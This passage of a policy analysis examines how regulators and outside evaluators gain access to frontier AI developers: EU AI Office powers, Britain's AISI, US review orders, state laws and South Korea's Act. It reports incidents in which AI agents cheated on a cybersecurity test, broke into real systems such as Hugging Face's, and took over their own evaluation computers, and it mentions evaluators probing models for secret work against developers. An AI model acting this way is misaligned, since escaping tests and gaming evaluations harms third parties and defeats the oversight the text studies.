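A company that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives the maximum for refusing information or access as 1%, but the Act sets that figure for misleading answers about AI systems. Lawfare calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Risking a fine that large would make sense only for a company that was hiding something worse or was ready to leave the European market.

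The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that if officials find a fault, they can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission must have made a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act, so it could not order these measures against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

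These powers depend on companies wanting to sell in Europe. The Commission can make a model unavailable in the EU, but it has no practical way to stop a company from training a model in the United States or to stop the company's American staff from using it.

### Entering offices under Article 75a

The AI Office can enter premises only when it supervises AI systems for which it is the sole enforcer. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, these are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in its group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Parliament and the member states left some specialised sectors to national regulators. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model also answers to its national authority.

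For these systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives officials powers similar to those of most inspectors in earlier sections. They can enter the company's business premises, read and copy records on any medium, ask staff for explanations, and record the answers. They can also appoint outside experts and auditors to help.

The AI Office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation. But it can use its powers before opening one, on its own initiative or after a complaint, so the text does not require suspicion for every visit. The text also does not require advance notice to the company, and the EU's general law on product checks, which Article 75a builds on, allows unannounced inspections. But the AI Office must tell the national authority before it arrives.

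Officials can seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. The Commission also uses seals in raids on suspected cartels. In 2008 it fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal on a door at its Munich offices, rejecting the company's suggestion that a cleaning product might have damaged it. A seal does not stop anyone from deleting files over the network, but the AI Office can also order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance. Officials would probably do best to deliver that order when they arrive.

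Officials cannot force their way in themselves. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help, and can call the police where appropriate. The fines that officials must mention at the start of an inspection go up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, well below the maximum for refusing access to a model. A large company may worry more about the police being called than about these fines.

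### What a national judge may check

Some EU countries require a judge's permission to inspect business premises. In those countries, the AI Office must apply for permission, and it can do so as a precaution before anyone has refused entry. This would avoid a delay like the 16 days the ICO waited to enter Cambridge Analytica's offices, provided the judge acts promptly, as the article requires.

The national judge checks that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. To decide this, the judge may ask why the AI Office suspects an infringement, how serious it would be and how the company was involved. But the judge cannot question whether the inspection is necessary or demand documents from the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can decide whether the Commission's inspection decision was lawful. These limits closely follow the rules for cartel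 raids and prevent courts in the 27 member states from reaching different views of the same decision.

Under *Barlow's*, an American magistrate asks whether a neutral plan led the agency to this company, and the agency need not suspect anything. A European judge may ask about suspicion, but no rule requires the AI Office to have a neutral plan. This could cause trouble for routine inspections, such as annual visits to every large developer, because officials would have no suspected infringement to describe if a judge asked for one. In cartel cases, the Court of Justice also expects the Commission to have reasonable grounds for suspicion before a raid. Judges might accept less for a safety inspection, since Article 75a allows visits before an investigation, but no company has yet brought the question to court.

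### Offices in Europe and computers elsewhere

Officials can enter only premises "located in the Union". Mistral, the leading French developer, has its headquarters and researchers in Paris, so inspectors could see most of what they wanted to. The leading American companies have European offices, but their main research teams and most of their training computers are in the United States. Chinese developers may have no European office. The power is therefore most effective for inspecting the EU's own companies, which do not have the most advanced models.

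Inspecting a European office may still be useful. Article 75a covers data whatever medium it is stored on, so officials at a Dublin office could probably read any file on an American server that the office's staff can open, as British officers can in London. The Act also counts a foreign company's authorised representative as an "operator", so inspectors could visit the representative. But the representative may be a small compliance firm that keeps documents and has no access to the model.

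The AI Office can also inspect remotely, which avoids the problem of distance. But remote inspection depends on the company's cooperation, because no police force will give officials in Brussels access to a server in Virginia if its owner refuses.

The second limit is that Article 75a concerns AI systems. An inspector in OpenAI's offices could examine how ChatGPT works and how the company handles complaints about it. It is less clear whether the inspector could also examine the safety tests of the underlying model. The article allows the AI Office to use what it collects for any purpose of the AI Act, which includes the rules on models. But officials have to state the subject of an inspection in advance, and a company could object that they were using a chatbot inspection as a pretext to examine a model. Article 92 would be a safer legal basis for examining the model itself, and it gives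 officials deeper technical access, but it does not let them enter premises or question staff.

### Models before release

The most serious gap concerns models not yet on the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the AI Office therefore has no authority over laboratory testing.

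Other parts of the Act suggest the opposite. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from development, as well as from sale and use. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they are developing such a model, which will often be before training is finished. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treated a model's life as beginning with its main training run. It adds on a question-and-answer page that different stages of development do not count as different models. This would make it harder for a company to claim that an unreleased update to a model already on sale is a separate research project.

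Suppose a company starts training a model in January, uses it from March to write code for its successor, and releases it in Europe in July. According to the Commission, the company must notify it early in the year and should be managing the risks from January. From July, the Commission can evaluate the model and request records going back to the start of training. Its legal position is weaker between January and July. If it demanded the weights in April, the company could argue that no general-purpose model legally existed yet, and a court might agree.

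If the company only ever used the model for its own work, the Commission might never gain the power to evaluate it. Under one of the Act's recitals, which guide courts but do not bind them, a company's own model does not count as on the market while it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a product sold in Europe might be essential to that product, though lawyers could dispute this for years.

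In accidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

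On that reading, officials can evaluate a model in testing only after it escapes. Their power over unreleased models is then like that of the American transportation investigators, who may enter only after a crash. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the Commission's plans who described a broader view, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the duty to assess risk already applied in the laboratory, the Commission would have a good argument for checking compliance there before anything escaped. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the dispute as the law's first enforcement test.

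### Objections and safeguards

Companies have reason to resist showing their weights and source code to officials, because a leak could destroy the value of a model that cost billions to train, and a stolen copy could itself be dangerous. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's information security before appointing them, and the expert must maintain that security and keep what they see confidential. The Commission can end the appointment of an expert who fails to protect secrets, but the weights may already have leaked by then. Because access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, companies have grounds to insist that officials test models on the company's own machines whenever possible.

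Leaks could also happen during a case, because a company facing a fine has the right to see the evidence, some of which may come from its competitors. Under the regulation, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts receive the full documents, and they may not pass them on to their client. The company sees versions with the secrets removed. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers.

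The Commission investigates, judges and fines, as the British factory inspectors did in 1833, and a company might also object to that. But companies have better protections than the mill owners had. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, though each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. The company can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice.

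Companies have weaker protections against an order that takes effect at once. The regulation sets no minimum time for a company to reply before the Commission imposes interim measures. A challenge in the EU's courts does not suspend a Commission decision unless the judges agree, so a company that disputes a demand for access may have to comply first or risk a fine. The US Supreme Court objected to a similar problem in *Patel*, where hotel operators could be punished before anyone had reviewed the demand.

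The Digital Omnibus also bars officials from using a broader power in older law to avoid any conditions it sets on the AI Office's powers, such as on-site inspection.

The American government objects on political grounds. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had also sent questions to Chinese developers. But most of the companies with the most advanced models are American, so even a neutral rule will mainly affect them.

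### Before August 2026: access by goodwill

Until the powers took effect, the AI Office relied on companies' cooperation. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports an official saying in March 2026 that some smaller companies had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information.

The largest companies also differed in the access they gave the Commission. OpenAI gave it access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos, whose hacking abilities had raised concern. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff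 members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A Commission spokesperson said that once the powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got any access it needed.

Voluntary access lets the company decide which model officials see and when. A company whose model might worry officials has the most reason to delay, so the differences between OpenAI and Anthropic may reflect their models at the time as much as their attitudes to regulation.

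### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that must be wrong, because MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* had reported by 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published on the weekend of the 29th, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes.

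About 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered how companies secure their models, use outside experts to test them and monitor them after release. The AI Office also sent guidance on how outside testing should work.

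The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. But requests about models are binding, according to Mondaq, so the title was rather misleading.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

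A company can answer every question in a letter honestly and still leave out an incident it has not noticed. Someone with access to its logs might find that incident, but the AI Office so far has only the company's replies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers made a similar argument. They urged the EU to move on to evaluations and to build the capacity to check what companies report, for example about their use of computing power.

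The two companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By then, neither the Commission nor the press had reported any evaluation under Article 92 or any inspection under Article 75a.

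Four months is a short time, and the Commission has long said it prefers dialogue to formal powers. It also could not have used its new powers to prevent the summer's break-ins, which became public before those powers began. But in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French campaign group, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Robert Carr also preferred persuasion after the Keighley fire, but he lost faith in it in less than three years.

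### Who would do the evaluating

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on its regulation and compliance team. Other counts of the safety or evaluation staff range from 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) to "over 40" in a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

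The 38 people amount to nearly four for each of the roughly ten companies with the most advanced models, while each factory inspector in 1833 had about 1,000 mills. But a mill inspector could learn the job in a few months, whereas evaluating a frontier model takes skills that the companies also compete for. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office's job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The post of lead scientific adviser stayed empty long after applications closed. By August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

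The scientific panel and outside experts can fill only some of the gap, because someone in the office has to decide which model to examine, what access to demand and whether to believe the results. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had access to the plant, but access alone did not help them.

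## Access by agreement: government testers and outside evaluators at AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team of outside researchers almost the same access to its internal systems as its employees have, though no law required it to. British government testers were already examining unreleased models on the same voluntary basis. The EU's AI Office, which can compel access, had so far only sent written questions.

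### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and leading AI companies have let it test their models before release. Companies can refuse testing without penalty, and the institute cannot order anyone to fix a fault or delay a release. It does have expertise and money. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (cited in Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

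Testing a model can be dangerous. In one exercise the institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The safeguards that normally block hacking were off, and the institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in total across 122 runs, 17 of them linked to Mythos 5.

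The institute published an account of the incident on 4 August and no longer connects models to the internet by default in such tests. It had found a serious fault, but it did so by letting the model cause the kind of harm that testing is meant to prevent. British workplace inspectors must consult suitable people about the risks before they test anything hazardous, and an AI inspectorate would need a similar rule.

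On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on computer security, made the request. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that the US came first "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

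Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying only a set of American organisations could use it for now. The company had declined twice within a month to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, but declined to comment on the White House's request.

The White House asked only for a delay, but a delay matters because companies now release new models so often. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. Waiting 30 days for an American review would take up most of that gap.

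### Review before release in the United States

The American review is based on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Because models are selected only for their hacking ability, the order does not cover a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping to design a biological weapon.

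The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences or permits. But that same month, the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, then told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" for a time.

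Hashim called this a "de facto licensing regime". He welcomed the government's action but objected that it had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release. The start-up Legion sued over the ban on Anthropic's models, arguing that it threatened the firm's existence. The NSA, whose analysts had been testing Mythos, reportedly lost access to it during the dispute.

A developer that turns down a voluntary review therefore has reason to worry about an export ban. This gives officials a good deal of leverage without the neutral plan or prior review that American courts expect of inspectors.

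The terms of the review are also confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, urged Trump to publish the terms. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and lead to regulatory capture.

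In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a 308-word White House accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to follow safety protocols, monitor their own progress and work with independent auditors or evaluators. The White House did not directly answer when the news agency AP asked how the government would check compliance. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law". Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that the voluntary commitments made under President Biden had at least included specific guidelines for tests.

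### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that the agents also took over the computers running their own evaluation. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later documented the incident with Redwood Research, another research group.

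These researchers arrived only after the event, and they needed OpenAI's consent. A review just before release would have come too late, because the harm happened while OpenAI was still testing. Examining only the finished product might also have missed the danger, because OpenAI found that its agents were more than 100 times less prone to compromise computer systems when running in the ordinary ChatGPT setup, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

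A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had got into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and gained access to files. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the Australian government did not learn of this until September and that officials made it public on the 23rd. By comparison, British boiler owners in 1882 had 24 hours to report an explosion. An agent's intrusion into a website is also harder to notice than a boiler explosion, so the website's owner may depend on the developer for a warning.

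California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Anthropic's own search for similar incidents shows that preparing records for outsiders can reveal problems before the outsiders examine anything. In July it scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had set them up wrongly. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a batch that its first scan had missed and found a fourth break-in there, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity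 incidents* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would let in embedded evaluators, outside experts with access to a company's internal systems and staff over a period of time. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

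That resembles the work of a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, except that Anthropic can choose its evaluators and send them away. The company acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations. Depending on the evaluation, they may see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and the systems that monitor its agents, and may question the engineers responsible. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

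- Apollo Research will examine whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
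- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training.

Goodfire's work comes closest to inspecting a plant under construction, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish its findings, though a team that helps debug a model is partly checking its own work.

Payment has caused the sharpest dispute. On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay Accenture directly. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum terms for independence, as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Under those terms, an AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, the two should have no other significant business together,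 and no payment should depend on the findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition, because it and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. An evaluator that sells Anthropic's products to its clients loses money if its report discourages them from buying. It is also a problem that the evaluator is paid by the company it evaluates, as the auditors in Gujarat were. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from governments or a pooled fund, much as it did in the Gujarat experiment.

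METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and would use its own funds for the embedded work. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that this access is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also objects that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR works in a building that hosts some of them, and that some of its funding can be traced to investors in Anthropic. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

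These ties are a weakness, and they exist because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them know each other. The NRC has the same problem with its resident inspectors and manages it with rotation and disclosure rules. Anthropic has started to set its own rules. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced METR's access on 15 October, the company said that evaluators should hold no shares in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

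METR is also small, with about 35 employees. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that a team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants also have more reports than they can follow up, but they can call on specialists elsewhere in the NRC.

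### What METR could and could not see

METR reviewed AI companies before it had employee-like access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in those months, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the agents the companies used internally. In May, after reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review. So an evaluator without legal powers can get a company to change a document, at least when the company cares about the evaluator's opinion.

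Anthropic's next risk report, in August, concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

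Access to an internal version of the report affected this verdict, because examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. But they had agreed to the review before METR received its wider access, and they relied on the internal report alone. Their position was like that of the superintendents of 1833, who could read a mill's register but not visit the mill floor. A reviewer who sees only what the company has written can find weak arguments in it, but has little chance of finding an incident that the company missed.

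Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed only minor points after hearing the company's comments. Readers still cannot tell whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review to be published.

METR saw much more for a second review, published on 5 November. Over about 11 weeks, it studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It concluded that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July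 models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

This time Anthropic did remove material. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR acknowledging that the published text omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster.

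His second reason is serious because publishing the details could increase the danger METR was measuring. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and it alone decided what to remove. METR's main protection was its right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on that material. A government inspector could have received the full evidence in confidence, as the EU's outside experts can, so that someone outside Anthropic and METR had checked it.

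### Speed and trust, and the freedom to refuse

The best argument for voluntary access is speed. Anthropic admitted METR's team 33 days after Amodei promised to, whereas the EU could not use its powers over models until two years after it passed the AI Act. A company and an evaluator can also change the terms of access as they learn what is useful, which a legislature would find hard to do while companies release new models every few weeks.

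The second argument for access by agreement is trust. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that "trusted relationships" let AISI test models that are much more capable than earlier ones, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Engineers may speak more openly to a researcher who wants to understand a problem than to an official who can fine their employer. The evaluators are often among the few people who know what to ask, and the AI Office has struggled to hire such people.

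Despite this trust, the institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1. An agreement lasts only while both sides want it, and in this case the company's own government wanted something else. Voluntary access also covers only companies willing to be examined, and a developer with something to hide can refuse evaluators or limit them to a safer subject.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, an employee who read about the dispute might hesitate before showing an evaluator a worrying result. Since 1844 British factory inspectors have had a legal right to question workers in private.

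Voluntary inspection tends to work better when a regulator can compel it, as the ICO could when it audited recruitment software. AI developers rarely face that prospect outside the EU, although some American bills would make independent assessment compulsory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Only the EU required model developers to undergo or carry out evaluations. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found, so a developer could usually release a model even if one of them concluded that it was too dangerous.

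## Laws and bills on AI in the United States and South Korea

No American law written for AI lets officials enter a developer's premises or examine a model before harm has occurred. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Illinois will also require them to undergo audits. South Korean officials can enter an AI company's offices, but only if they have received a complaint or suspect that the company has broken the law.

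### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most of these reports come after harm, because the theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. (A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count earlier.)

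The company writes the framework, which describes its safety work. California can penalise a company for breaking the promises it makes there, but it has to learn of the breach from the company, a whistleblower or the press. Larger developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal deployment, normally every three months. These summaries give officials some information about models before release, though the company decides what they include.

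California's attorney general can also use the state's general Government Code to subpoena witnesses and to inspect and copy a company's records during an investigation. He cannot enter the company's premises at will, and if the company refuses to comply, he may have to go to court.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The department's examiners routinely work inside banks and insurers, but the Act does not give them the right to do so at AI developers.

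Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will see material that the public does not, but state officials will still rely on the auditors' examinations instead of conducting their own.

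The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a good reason not to write a long list of technical requirements into law, but a weaker reason to keep inspectors out, since inspection can help officials learn which rules are needed.

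### South Korea's right of entry

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 40, officials of the Ministry of Science and ICT can demand material from an AI company and enter its places of business to examine books, documents and other items. They can use these powers only if they have found or suspect a breach of certain duties, or have received a report or complaint about one. The duties are to label AI-generated content, to manage the safety of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and to protect people affected by "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and hiring.

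This is a pre-incident power because officials can use it before anyone is hurt. But they can't make routine visits, as American mine inspectors do. They need grounds for suspicion, which a company that hides its problems well may never give them.

A general law on administrative investigations sets most of the procedure. Officials normally give seven days' written notice, but can arrive without it if a warning might lead the company to destroy evidence. Unlike the EU's rules, the Act does not explicitly give officials a right to obtain model weights or run tests, so a company could argue that they may read its safety records but not examine the model itself.

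If officials find a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it. A company that disobeys the order faces a small fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The Act sets no separate fine for refusing entry, so a company could turn officials away and risk little until they proved a breach by other means.

The government also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not impose fines and would investigate only after serious events such as deaths or human rights violations. In its first year, the power has therefore been more for investigating serious incidents in practice than for inspecting companies before one occurs.

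### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed federal proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It has three tiers of developer, and each tier has all the duties of the one below:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It must publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
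- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over three years. It must keep a licensed private verifier to assess its safety continuously. Probably about five companies qualify.

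The definition of an incident is broader than California's. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so developers would probably have had to report the summer's break-ins within three days.

The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily by following it. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Auditors can see records and systems and question staff, though the company may make them read documents on site and restrict their notes.

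The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It assesses internal deployment as well as release. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that. At least every six months, the verifier must send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not remove findings first, as Anthropic did with METR's second review.

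A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the reports. Section 5(h) would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example to check earlier findings or follow up on a change in risk. Section 5(n) would let officials see the unredacted report and supporting materials on request. Together, these sections would let the government direct an examination before any harm occurred, but a private body would have to carry it out. The bill does not let Commerce officials enter a developer's premises or test a model themselves.

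A company that denied its verifier access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The maximum over a year, $365 million, is more than a fifth of the average annual revenue of a company that had just reached the top tier, but would be a far smaller burden for the biggest developers. The list of violations that carry this penalty omits section 5(n), so a company that refused to give officials the verifier's materials would face only a court order to hand them over. The omission appears to be a drafting error, because the list includes a clause that places no duty on developers.

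Below the top tier, officials would depend on paperwork, and the bill is inconsistent about whether they would get it unredacted. One clause gives them only a redacted copy of the annual audit on request, while another requires the company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

### Emergency orders and the override of state law

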